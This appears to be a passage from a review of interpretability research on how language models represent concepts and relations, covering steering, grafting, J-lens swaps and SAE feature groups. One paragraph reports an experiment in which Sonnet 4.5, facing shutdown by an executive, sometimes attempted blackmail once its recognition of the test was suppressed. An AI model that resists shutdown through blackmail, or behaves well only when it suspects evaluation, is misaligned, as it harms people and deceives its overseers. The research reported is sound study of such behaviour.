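Choosing heads because they group prompts by relation guarantees some grouping, just as choosing the best of 2,000 dictionary entries guarantees some correlation with a part of speech. The researchers also searched the same models for heads that track "previous" and "next", which provides a rough check on this effect. The highest score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the verbal relations, so searching all the heads doesn't produce a high score for every pair of categories.

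In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson extended the work to seven relations and four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles across open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, but had an average similarity of 0.90 within one type of format. The two kinds of vector came from mostly different heads, with between zero and four of the top 20 shared, depending on the model.

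One of their steering tests illustrates the difference. The prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English–French translation and ended with "salty". Llama-3.1 70B initially gave "sweet" a probability of 2 percent. Opiełka and colleagues then added antonym vectors that they had extracted from different formats:

| Format used to extract the vector | Largest increase with the function vector | Largest increase with the concept vector |
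|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of a French word, 31 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

The wider tests showed a similar pattern to this single query. Function vectors worked better when the formats matched, while concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. In the 2025 study, however, antonym concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. The later study tried several strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best for each model, which may explain some of the improvement.

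A concept vector is thus a better candidate for a state that tracks a relation, but the evidence that models rely on it is weaker. Without examples in the prompt, concept vectors succeeded 14 percent of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 percent in the 70-billion-parameter one. In 2026, Opiełka and colleagues also repeated the replacement test with head outputs from a different format, a change that should have favored heads that ignore format, but the test again identified the function-vector heads.

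### Why "previous" and "next" failed

Opiełka and colleagues searched for "previous" and "next" using two kinds of task. One used familiar lists, as in "Monday → Tuesday" or "seven → eight". In the other, the model saw a row of symbols and words, such as ". big mask . * control . house", and had to give the word after the asterisk, here "control". They found no head that grouped the "next" prompts together across these tasks. Prompts clustered instead by list or by whether they contained words or letters.

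The 70-billion-parameter model still solved 98 percent of the list problems and 62 percent of the asterisk problems. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that it uses other strategies in place of a general concept of "next", and that this limits how well it handles unfamiliar sequences. They tested this with puzzles of the form "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?". Accuracy was 35 percent with the normal alphabet, fell to 10 percent and then 5 percent as they scrambled the letters more, and reached zero for the two most scrambled alphabets.

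These puzzles only weakly support the explanation. There were 20 prompts per alphabet, so 35 percent is only seven right answers. The model also failed on 13 puzzles in which "next" had its most familiar meaning, so something else must have made those difficult.

The two "next" tasks may also have less in common than their name suggests. To get from Monday to Tuesday, a model has to recall a fixed order from training. To answer the asterisk problem, it has to find a position in the prompt and skip over the dots. A network could solve them with unrelated computations, without forming a shared state. Opiełka and colleagues also acknowledge that their method looks only for linear representations, so it could miss nonlinear ones.

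### Stories about buying food

Wu and colleagues looked for a state that tracks a story pattern spanning several sentences, in which someone visits a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. They took the hidden states at the end of each sentence and used population averaging on 20 stories with this pattern and 13 controls without it, then tested the result on 18 new stories with the pattern and 15 without. They report that the state occurred at sentence boundaries in the patterned stories but not in the controls, and they interpret it as a narrative schema "beyond surface-level concepts or syntax".

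Reading the state at the end of a sentence makes sense because the current token there is usually a full stop, whatever the story is about, so a record of the current token can't explain the result. But shared vocabulary could explain it, because stories about buying and eating food are likely to contain words such as "bakery", "sandwich" and "delicious", and the state at a full stop can include information from all the words before it. Wu and colleagues don't report matching the vocabulary of the two groups. The method also sets its tolerance by how well the region separates the training stories from their controls, so it would readily use a difference in topic.

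The position of the readings is another reason to doubt that the region tracks the story pattern, which only the last sentence completes. Llama-3 has no access to later text, so at the end of "Maya walked to the bakery" its state can't include the purchase or the meal, except as something likely to follow. If that state is already in the region, the region tracks something available in the first sentence, such as the presence of a food shop.

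Two sets of new stories would help to separate the explanations. One would keep the words but break the pattern by reordering the sentences, so that Maya reacts to a sandwich, eats it, buys it and then arrives at the shop. The other would keep the pattern but change the words, so that she visits a bookshop, buys a novel, reads it and loves it. A state that tracks the story pattern should be absent at the end of the shuffled story and present at the end of the bookshop story, while a state that tracks food should show the reverse. The test would also need more stories, because even zero false positives on 15 controls is compatible with a long-run false-positive rate of up to about 18 percent.

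A study of emotions supports the more modest claim that sentence ends carry information about the story so far. In *Meandering on Manifolds*, researchers at the AI company Goodfire gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate the story from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They separately recorded the hidden state at the last token of each sentence, without asking the model anything, and could predict emotion from it very accurately. As a story's mood changed, the states followed a path along a curved surface whose regions correspond to different emotions.

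The accompanying paper, *Stories in Space* (2026), defines the model's position on this path as a probability distribution over emotions given the text so far. A story pattern would then be a characteristic route through many states, so a single average over all its sentence ends could obscure the sequence that defines it. Vocabulary remains a possible explanation here too, since sad passages tend to contain words like "wept".

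### Books, languages and fictional worlds

Prompts can also share a subject or a type of text. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026), Chytas and Singh gave Llama-3.1-8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" have almost no important words in common, but at layer 24 their hidden states were close to each other and to those of the other prompts about *The Lord of the Rings*. The hidden states for the prompts about Narnia, *Star Wars* and Harry Potter formed three separate groups.

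Chytas and Singh average the hidden states for each group, as in the first step of population averaging, but keep all the coordinates. They choose the layer with the largest value of

separation = average distance between the group averages − average distance of prompts from their own group average

In Llama-3.1-8B, they found the groups most distinct at layer 18 for books, 19 for programming languages, 24 for fictional worlds and 27 for natural languages. The groups may have begun to form earlier. This order doesn't seem to hold for all models. In Qwen2.5-7B, programming languages came before books, at layers 22 and 23. Both layers are also much closer to the output, since Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers.

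The evidence that these groups reflect more than shared vocabulary is uneven. Python programs share keywords and punctuation, and French texts share French words, so it is unsurprising that languages form separate groups. The groups for fictional worlds are more interesting, because the model must have learned that Gandalf and Mount Doom belong together. When Chytas and Singh applied the model's output step to the group averages, the top tokens for *The Lord of the Rings* included "Tolkien", "Auckland" and "NZ" (the films were shot in New Zealand), and those for Harry Potter included the pound sign. Some of these tokens appeared nowhere in the prompts. However, these groups may still reflect shared vocabulary, because by layer 24 of 32 the model may already be preparing its answer, and the answers to two questions about Middle-earth are likely to share some words.

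Chytas and Singh ran a larger test using questions about invented authors, on whom other researchers had trained the model. They stored an average state for each author to be removed and blocked any response whose state was too similar to it. On the hardest version of the test, they could block more than 90 percent of the relevant questions while keeping the model useful for other questions. However, if questions about an author usually include the author's name, the method may be detecting the name rather than the author.

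They also added the average state for one programming language while the model was processing code in another. The model then rewrote the code in the target language without being told to translate, and another AI model judged the results good. The states at layer 19 therefore influence which language the model writes, whatever combination of syntax and vocabulary they track.

Some groups split into smaller ones. Python programs divided into object-oriented and procedural solutions. At layer 16, arithmetic prompts grouped first by number of digits, then by addition or subtraction, then by the number added or subtracted. English sentences formed two groups when they came from two datasets with different styles. If a researcher takes all the English examples from one collection and all the Spanish ones from another, the "English" state may partly track the collection.

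Chytas and Singh explain these groups with a theory of attractors. A simple example is the rule "halve the number and add one", applied repeatedly. Starting from 0, it gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75; starting from 10, it gives 6, 4 and 3. Both sequences approach 2, the attractor. By analogy, a model's layers would repeatedly pull related prompts toward the same region.

The analogy is loose, because a transformer applies each of its layers once, and each layer has different weights. To test it, Chytas and Singh fitted one contracting rule per concept that would carry the states from layer 0 to the later layer when applied repeatedly. For 4,096 coordinates, such a rule can have a matrix with about 16.8 million entries, so it could fit a handful of prompts even if the layers worked in some other way. The observed grouping of the prompts does not depend on the theory.

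### Staying in a category or leaving it

The states described so far reflect what a text is about or what a prompt asks for. A state could also reflect what the model is doing at a particular stage of a task. When people list as many animals as they can, they tend to name several from one category, such as farm animals, before switching to another, such as sea animals. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) gave this exercise to five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it.

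They first examined particular words and categories with the J-lens, which links a hidden state to the words it promotes. The model became more likely to switch categories as it used up the current category's animals among the 25 strongest J-lens words. Labels such as "water" also grew stronger before the model moved into the corresponding category. These results concern the content of the list, and a model might have a different state for each category it could switch to.

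The more surprising result is a general direction for switching between categories. Leckie and colleagues took the hidden states just before each new animal, reduced them to 30 dimensions and trained a classifier to predict whether the model was about to switch. They tested it on animal categories absent from its training data, so it couldn't succeed by learning, for example, that the model often switches after farm animals. In Gemma-2-9B, the best layer scored 0.72, which means the classifier ranks a random state before a switch above a random state before a non-switch 72 percent of the time. At the switch itself, the score was 0.87. The signal also grew stronger as the model spent longer in a category.

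Adding the switching direction at layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B raised the share of switches from 29 to 70 percent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 7 percent. At the most effective layers of every model, its effect differed significantly from that of random directions of the same size. The strength of the effect varied widely by model and layer, and subtraction worked poorly in one of the Llama models.

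The direction may not track switching itself. Models gave lower probabilities to their next word before a switch, so the direction might represent uncertainty about what to say next, which could in turn lead to more switching. The published example is compatible with this. With the direction added, Gemma named unusual animals such as "firefly" and "pangolin", and named the sloth twice. With it subtracted, Gemma named mostly farm animals and kept repeating the cow and the goat. Comparing switches and non-switches with equally probable next words would show whether the direction still distinguishes them when uncertainty is held constant.

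The experiments also used only lists of animals. If a direction learned from these lists predicted switches in lists of foods or cities, the case for a general state would be much stronger.

### Phases of reasoning

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, often with recognizable phases such as checking a result or abandoning an approach. Leckie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Venhoff and colleagues that linked backtracking and expressions of uncertainty to specific directions in the hidden states of such models. Steering along these directions changed how readily the models backtracked or expressed uncertainty. This is the closest parallel to the switching result, but it is again unclear whether the directions track the behavior or the vocabulary, because models often mark a change of approach with a word like "Wait".

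Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, studied the path of the hidden states over a whole solution. They projected the final-layer states onto eight directions, chosen to bring out differences between correct and incorrect solutions, and computed two measures. Displacement is the distance between the first and last states, divided by the number of tokens T:

displacement = ‖last state − first state‖ / T

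Curvature measures how sharply the path turns from one token to the next. Correct solutions tended to have high displacement and low curvature, and incorrect ones the reverse. Jiang and colleagues interpret high displacement as growing certainty and high curvature as a "hesitation loop", in which the model alternates between exploring and reflecting.

Together the two measures predicted correctness fairly well. For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, they scored 0.83 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 0.76 for a simpler classifier trained on labeled examples. On the MATH benchmark the scores were nearly equal, at 0.749 and 0.747.

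Successful prediction doesn't establish the interpretation, because simpler properties of a path could produce the same pattern. A path that covers a distance of 6 in 100 tokens has a displacement of 0.06, but if it takes 300 tokens, the displacement is 0.02. If wrong solutions are usually longer, they will have lower displacement for that reason alone. Displacement and curvature also depend on each other. Halving a path's size without changing its shape halves the displacement and doubles the curvature, so a difference in step size alone could move them in opposite directions.

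Hesitation is a recurring state only if the hidden states at separate moments of hesitation are close to one another, in new problems as well as in those used to find the pattern. A sharp change of direction in the hidden states at each moment doesn't show this. A researcher could mark the places where a model abandons an approach, fit a region to the hidden states at some of them and test it on the rest, including places where the model changes course without writing "Wait". Cases where it writes "Wait" and then carries on as before would be equally useful, because a state for backtracking should be absent there.

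## What happens when a state is inserted or removed

A researcher may be able to detect a concept from a part of the hidden state that doesn't affect what the model writes. For example, a few coordinates might always take the same values at "cheese" while the later layers respond only to other coordinates. A detector that used those few coordinates would work perfectly, but it wouldn't show how the model comes to write about cheese.

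To find out whether a model uses a state, a researcher has to change the state and look at the output. Insertion tests whether the state can produce a behavior, and removal tests whether the behavior depends on it. The results can differ. If a model stores a fact in two places, inserting a new value in either place may be enough to change its answer, while removing one copy may change nothing.

### Replacing the state of a small network

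Wu and colleagues began with the recurrent network that predicts the next letter of sequences containing ABCD. After the network had read E and then A, and so predicted B, they replaced its hidden state with the one for A, B or C and gave it B, C or D, respectively, as the next input. Its predictions changed to C, D and E, as expected.

This result doesn't separate the effect of the state from that of the input, because both changed. In these sequences C always follows B, so a network that ignored its hidden state and used only the current letter could make the same predictions. A better test would keep the letter the same and change only the state. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network on the words AB, ABCD and CDAB among Es. The letter after D is E in ABCD and A in CDAB, so swapping the states from just before the two Ds should swap the two predictions.

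They also tested whether replacing the state, which they call grafting, could help a network reuse what it had learned. They trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, then continued training on sequences with a new word, ABCDLMN. One network received no grafts, and its performance declined. In the other, whenever it read D, they inserted the typical state for reading K after J. The network predicts L from that state, as it does in JKLMN. It predicted the new sequence more accurately than the one without grafts.

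Grafting only the input didn't help. If this meant replacing D with K, the failure is good evidence that the hidden state matters, because L always followed K in the earlier training. The network's equations are linear, so the score for each possible next letter is the sum of a part from the current letter, a part from the previous hidden state, and a constant. The hidden state's part can therefore outweigh the new letter's. If K adds 3 to the score for L but the state left by ABC adds 4 to the score for E, the network will still predict E.

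The state graft supplies part of the answer, though, because Wu and colleagues knew that L came next and inserted a state that predicts L each time. The experiment shows that this state is enough to restart a familiar sequence. It would show that the network had learned to combine the two parts only if the advantage persisted after the grafting stopped, and they don't report testing this.

### Grafting and freezing in Llama-3

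For Llama-3, Wu and colleagues had found a subset of coordinates, and their average values, for each of the words "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake". They gave the model a prompt, replaced the values of one word's coordinates at one token with the stored averages, and let the model continue. For example, if the subset contains coordinates 1 and 3, with averages 1.0 and −0.5, grafting changes the state (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) to (1.0, 0.7, −0.5).

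Each graft made the model more likely to write about the graft's topic. Wu and colleagues give examples in their NeurIPS slides for the prompt "Hello, how are you doing?". Without a graft, the model generated a self-introduction from a young law student who loved art and literature. With the "cake" graft, it generated text about whether all cakes are sweet. One reply with the "cheese" graft began "The best part of the cheese".

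The slides also present a larger test, labeled N = 100, and conclude that grafting works "for many concepts and query types". It is unclear from the label whether the 100 items are concepts, prompts or generated texts, and this affects how precise the result is. For example, if 70 of 100 independent texts mentioned the concept, the long-run rate would probably lie between 60 and 78 percent, but the uncertainty would be greater if the 100 texts came from only a handful of prompts.

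A general disturbance can't explain the effect, since different grafts led to different topics. But some success is almost guaranteed, because later tokens in a decoder get information about an earlier token only through its hidden states. If a researcher replaced all the coordinates at every layer with those recorded at "cheese", later tokens would receive the same information as if the word had been there. A useful comparison would be to graft an equal number of coordinates from outside the subset, also set to their "cheese" averages. If this worked just as well, the subset would have no special role.

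A strong insertion can also make a model mention a topic through a state that it never uses naturally. Let u be the row of the output matrix that gives the score for "cheese". Ignoring the final rescaling, adding α times u to the last hidden state h changes that score to

u·(h + αu) = u·h + α‖u‖²

For any prompt, a large enough α makes "cheese" the most likely next word. The evidence would be more convincing if the model also reasoned correctly with the inserted concept, for instance by answering a question about it.

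Wu and colleagues tested removal by setting a word's subset to zero, which they call freezing. They found that freezing could stop the model from writing the word in response to prompts that would normally produce it.

### Why zero is not a neutral value

Setting a coordinate to zero does more than remove a concept if the coordinate is rarely near zero. Population averaging can select coordinates that barely vary between tokens. If one of them nearly always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, setting it to zero removes no information about a concept such as cheese, but it gives the later layers a value that never occurred in training. Setting it to its average over ordinary text would remove whatever it encodes with a much smaller change, usually no more than about 0.1.

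Rescaling can spread the damage from an edit to coordinates the researcher didn't change. Llama-3 rescales the hidden state before every attention and feed-forward step. For example, rescaling (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher first sets the second coordinate to zero, rescaling gives (1, 0), so the first coordinate ends up two-thirds larger than it would have been without the edit.

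A frozen model that avoids the word "cheese" may have lost access to the concept, or it may have become worse at writing about food or at writing in general.

### Swapping one concept for another

The Transformer Circuits Thread study that introduced the J-lens, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarized in July, used an intervention that avoids some of these problems. It exchanges the amounts of two concepts in a hidden state:

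new state = h + V(c′ − c)

Here V contains the J-lens vectors of the two concepts, and c lists how much of each the state h contains. The vector c′ lists the same two amounts in reverse order, so the strength of the insertion comes from the state itself. If the J-lens vectors lie along the first two axes, the state (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) becomes (0.1, 0.8, 0.5). The third coordinate and the state's length stay the same.

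The researchers used prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they swapped the states for "spider" and "ant" at every token, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. A model only pushed toward the topic of ants would more likely have written "ant". Across 50 such prompts, the swap made the answer matching the swapped-in concept the model's top answer in 54 percent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

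The vector for "ant" might already contain some of the answer "6", in which case the swap would bypass the intermediate step. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. If that swap had worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

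The researchers then replaced the state for "France" with the one for "China", and the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the state than a change of topic would be, because each question requires the model to do something different with the same altered state.

The wider test was less successful. It covered 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials (40 percent), and doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly, so the France example comes from the most favorable category. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens readout. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them in directions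 that the J-lens doesn't capture.

Inserting a concept also doesn't always force the model to name it. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity and asked what it noticed. They then added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the states of the user's message. The model mentioned lightning when it named the thought, but not earlier in its reply.

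### Information that is readable but not used

The researchers also tested which part of an averaged state affects the model's answers. For each unstated intermediate concept, such as China, they averaged the hidden states over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into a part made of J-lens vectors, which typically held 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and a remainder.

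Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent, and on 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values. So most of what an average picks up about a concept may have little influence on the answer, except where later layers convert it into the smaller J-lens part. Population averaging selects coordinates that are stable, whether or not they influence the answer.

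Whether the model uses a state can also depend on the task. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, each with a question, and replaced the passage's language with another in the model's states for the question. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model named French as the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally common in the J-lens readouts for both kinds of task, so one couldn't have predicted this difference from the readouts alone.

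The researchers changed the states only at the question, so the model could still get the language from the unaltered passage. The result therefore doesn't mean the model can write Spanish without any representation of the language.

A counting experiment avoids this limitation because the researchers applied the swap everywhere. They gave the model text with lines of roughly equal length. In one example, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the reported line length from 46 to 65, but didn't change where the model broke the next line. The J-lens readouts contained no numbers while the model was just continuing the text. The model must therefore track line length in a form that the J-lens doesn't read.

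### Suppressing the strongest concepts

The researchers next removed J-lens content more broadly, subtracting the state's projection onto the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token across a range of middle layers. They spared words that the unmodified model was already likely to write next, to disrupt its intermediate steps rather than its output.

Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero when the intervention covered the widest range of layers. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia and sonnets fell well below that of unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its performance on math problems fell less when it wrote out its steps. The researchers attribute this to the text holding intermediate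 results that the hidden states would otherwise have to carry.

They interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. The task format could explain some of the pattern, because a model can tolerate more disturbance when choosing among a few options than when writing a sonnet. Math is an exception, since performance on the same problems was more robust when the model had to write more.

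In a more specific test, the researchers removed 28 directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5. The model was playing an assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down. Before the removal, it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs and said the situation was a test in 71 percent of them. Afterwards, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs and mentioned a test in 3 percent. This suggests that recognizing the test helped prevent blackmail, although in most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. Removing equally active directions for unrelated words would show how much of the change came from disturbing the model.

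### Groups of features for concepts and relations

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, changed groups of SAE features instead of coordinates or single directions. The study, published at ACL in July 2026, mostly used Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt, they took the five most active features at every token and layer, and discarded those that respond to more than 1 percent of tokens in ordinary text. They then linked features in neighboring layers if their activity across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. From the resulting groups, they chose those that best represented a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital of".

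Given a prompt about China's capital, the model assigned "Beijing" a probability of 97 percent. Setting the China group to zero pushed "Beijing" out of the top five answers, which became Madrid, Warsaw, Rome, Paris and Berlin. The model could still name capitals but no longer picked the one for the right country. Removing the "capital of" group instead made "China" one of the most likely answers.

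Zeroing is less of a problem here than in Wu and colleagues' freezing experiment. These features are inactive on at least 99 percent of tokens, so zero is their normal value.

The researchers then tried new prompts with a different format, setting the groups for the prompt's concept or relation to zero and raising the activity of other groups. When they replaced the groups for both the concept and the relation in a question about China's currency with those for "Nigeria" and "capital of", the model gave "Abuja" a probability of 70 percent. The table shows how often such interventions produced the intended answer.

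| What they changed | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Pushing the model toward the topic of Nigeria would not by itself produce "Abuja", so the combined results are good evidence that the model can use the two groups together. On the verb tasks, attempts to switch the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never succeeded, although adding a function vector can make a model give antonyms. Many of the failed outputs were unintelligible or unrelated to the prompt.

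Stronger changes often made the results worse. For country concepts, raising each feature by 10 percent of its highest recorded activity succeeded 96 percent of the time, but raising it by 25 percent succeeded only 22 percent of the time. This is evidence against the idea that any sufficiently strong change would work. But Deng and colleagues chose the strength with the highest success rate for each task, so the best figures are somewhat optimistic. They also changed features in many layers at once, and the combined change may be large even when each one is small.

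### Random changes and damage to other text

Any large change to a hidden state can alter the output, so an experiment needs to compare the intervention with a random change of the same size. It also needs to test the model on unrelated text, to show that the model lost a concept rather than its general ability. The experiments differ in how well they meet these requirements.

| Experiment | Comparison | Test for wider damage |
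|---|---|---|
| Grafting and freezing in Llama-3 | No random patterns reported | None reported |
| Suppressing J-lens content | Random directions | Ordinary text and a set of 14 tasks |
| Changing SAE feature groups | The single most influential feature | Accuracy on other questions |

Removing the same number of directions from a state can change it by different amounts. In a state with 4,096 coordinates, ten random directions contain on average about 0.2 percent of the squared length, while the most active J-lens vectors are likely to contain much more. In a test where models narrated their stream of consciousness, the J-lens researchers compared suppressing J-lens content with making other changes of the same size. Suppression made the narration much more mechanical in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the other changes had little effect.

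They also switched off the 1 percent of middle-layer attention heads that best carry J-lens directions between tokens and, as a comparison, the same number of random heads from the same layers. The rate at which the model reported an inserted concept fell from 54 to 9 percent with the selected heads off, but did not fall with the random heads off. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's most likely next word at 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads, so the damage mostly spared ordinary prediction.

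Deng and colleagues found that changing only the most influential feature succeeded 83 percent of the time for country concepts, 83 percent for relations and 75 percent for both. Changing whole groups of features worked better, but it is a larger intervention, so random groups of the same size would be a fairer comparison. Removing groups for country facts left accuracy at 100 percent on other country questions and on verbs, and at 93 percent on translation. Removing verb groups was much less specific and reduced accuracy to between 63 and 73 percent on all three kinds of task. These questions have short answers, so the tests could miss damage to longer text.

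For freezing in Llama-3, both checks would be simple to run. A researcher could zero the "cheese" subset, then make an equally large change to randomly chosen coordinates, and measure how each affects the model's predictions on passages about cheese, other foods and an unrelated subject such as tax law. If the subset encodes cheese, zeroing it should worsen predictions on the cheese passages much more than the random change does, and worsen predictions on the other passages about the same amount or less.

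## How far context moves a state

Grafting and freezing treat a word as having one stored pattern that a researcher can insert or erase. A model might instead use a few patterns for the same word, or a slightly different one in every sentence. Researchers can most easily tell which is the case in a small network trained on artificial sequences, because the sequences determine how many states a good predictor needs.

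### Two uses of the same letters

Wu and colleagues used sequences in which CDAB, AB and ABCD appear among Es. The letter after D is A in CDAB but E in ABCD. The network's output step uses only the current letter and the hidden state, so a network that predicts both continuations correctly must have a different hidden state at D in each case.

To predict perfectly, the network needs two states at C as well as two at D, even though D always follows C. The hidden state is the network's only record of earlier letters, so if it were the same at both Cs, it would be the same at both Ds. If at least one E separates the words, A and B also need two states each, because the B in CDAB always ends the word, while a word that begins with AB may continue. With one more for E, a perfect predictor needs nine states for five letters.

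Over ten runs, Wu and colleagues found that trained networks passed through more distinct states than untrained ones. Discrete sequence chunking also built a larger dictionary from the trained networks' activity, even after excluding rare chunks. Random weights also carry some of the past forward, so an untrained network's states at the two Ds aren't identical, but the difference can fade quickly. For example, if the states just before the two Cs are 1 apart and each update halves the difference, the states are 0.5 apart at C and 0.25 apart at D, which may be too close for the clustering to separate. Training has to keep the difference large enough to change a prediction two letters later.

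Wu and colleagues' warning about using too many clusters applies to these counts, since a state near a cluster border on three coordinates can appear as up to eight different strings. This affects the comparison with untrained networks less than the raw count, because clustering can inflate the counts for both trained and untrained networks. A better count could merge two strings for the same letter whenever the network makes the same predictions after either one, whatever letters follow. A well-trained network should then have about nine states left in the CDAB task.

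Wu and colleagues also expected more deeply nested words to require more states, because more depends on context. But shared parts can reduce the number of states needed. A network doesn't need to distinguish AB from ABCD until the third letter, so it can use the same states for the first two letters of both words. One could test whether the extra chunks in their nested sequences came from nesting or from the larger vocabulary by training another network on the same number of words, with the same lengths but made of random letters.

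### A word as a cloud of points

Ordinary text puts a word in far more contexts than these sequences do, so its states may not fall into a short list. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, treat a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context in which the word appears. They measure the effect of a context as a displacement:

displacement = state of the word in the new context − state of the word in a neutral context

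The neutral context was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. Five other contexts drew attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. Hu and colleagues computed displacements for about 1,000 words at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the layers.

One paper concludes that context moves each word in its own direction. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the direction along which these displacements varied most accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of their variance. This figure leaves out any movement common to all the displacements, because computing variance starts by subtracting the average.

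Another of their measures suggests that the common part is large. The mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart. The share of a displacement's squared length that lies along the average direction is about 62 percent at 38 degrees and 41 percent at 50 degrees. The context sentences probably produce much of this common shift, since every word in a sentence follows the same words.

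A common shift matters for recurring states because it moves every state without changing the distances between them. Suppose that "cheese", "cake" and "wine" are at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3), and that a context adds (5, 5) to all three. They are now at (6, 5), (7, 5) and (6, 8), as far from one another as before, but a small region fitted around the old "cheese" state would miss the new one.

The individual part of the displacement was related to two properties of the words. Words with many close neighbors in meaning moved less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32. Concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41. The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation in rank. Hu and colleagues balanced the two properties against each other, but word frequency could still contribute to both results.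 Their measure of direction compares different words within one context, so it shows that abstract words depart more from the common shift. It does not support their description of abstract words as moving in more varied directions from one context to another.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether one model's displacements could help predict another's. For each held-out word, they measured how similar its direction of movement was to other words' in the first model, then used those similarities as weights to average the other words' displacements in the second. For example, if the similarity to "cheese" is 0.8 for "bread" and 0.2 for "justice", and the second model moves "bread" by (1, 0) and "justice" by (0, 1), the prediction for "cheese" is (0.8, 0.2). These predictions were better than those from shuffled weights or random vectors, both for the size of the displacement and for the part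 of its direction specific to the word. How a word responds to context is therefore partly predictable.

To study the clouds themselves, Hu and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words. They measured how similar a word's 100 states were to one another and compared these similarities between models. This doesn't show whether a cloud is one continuous spread or several separate clumps. "Bat" could have one clump for the animal and one for sports equipment, while "belief" could have a single spread. Clumps would not be surprising, since broader groups such as Python programs split into smaller ones in Chytas and Singh's study. The comparison also doesn't show whether the clouds of different words overlap, which determines how well a region can detect a word.

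### Relations that survive a change of examples

If contexts shift many concepts together, the relations between concepts could be stable even when their positions aren't. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama-3-70B descriptions of objects and asked for the matching word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Before each description, the prompt included 1 to 120 other descriptions with their words.

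For each set of examples, Xu and colleagues took the hidden state the model formed from every description and computed how similar each pair of concepts was. They then correlated these similarities between sets of examples, much as Opiełka and colleagues did to compare attention heads. The correlation with the 120-example structure was 0.800 with one example in the prompt and 0.970 with 24. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model converges on a "context-independent" structure. The structure is also meaningful, because its similarities matched people's ratings of word pairs better than similarities from older word embeddings did.

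However, the prompts varied less than the conclusion suggests, because they all used the same kind of example and differed only in the number and choice of examples. The model also predicts the word from these states, so the convergence may partly reflect growing certainty about what to write. The model named 79.5 percent of descriptions correctly with 1 example and 89.5 percent with 24. This share had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the alignment of the structures, but any two quantities that rise steadily with the number of examples will have a high rank correlation.

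Ordinary examples can counteract a misleading one. Xu and colleagues paired the description they were testing with an arbitrary symbol. When this was the only example, the model copied the symbol, but as they added correct examples of other concepts, it shifted to the right word. A harder test of stability would use a prompt that consistently gives familiar words a new role.

### Prompts that rearrange familiar words

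In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math" on a square grid. They generated a list of words by moving at random from each word to one of its neighbors. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only this list, so to continue it correctly, the model had to infer which words were neighbors.

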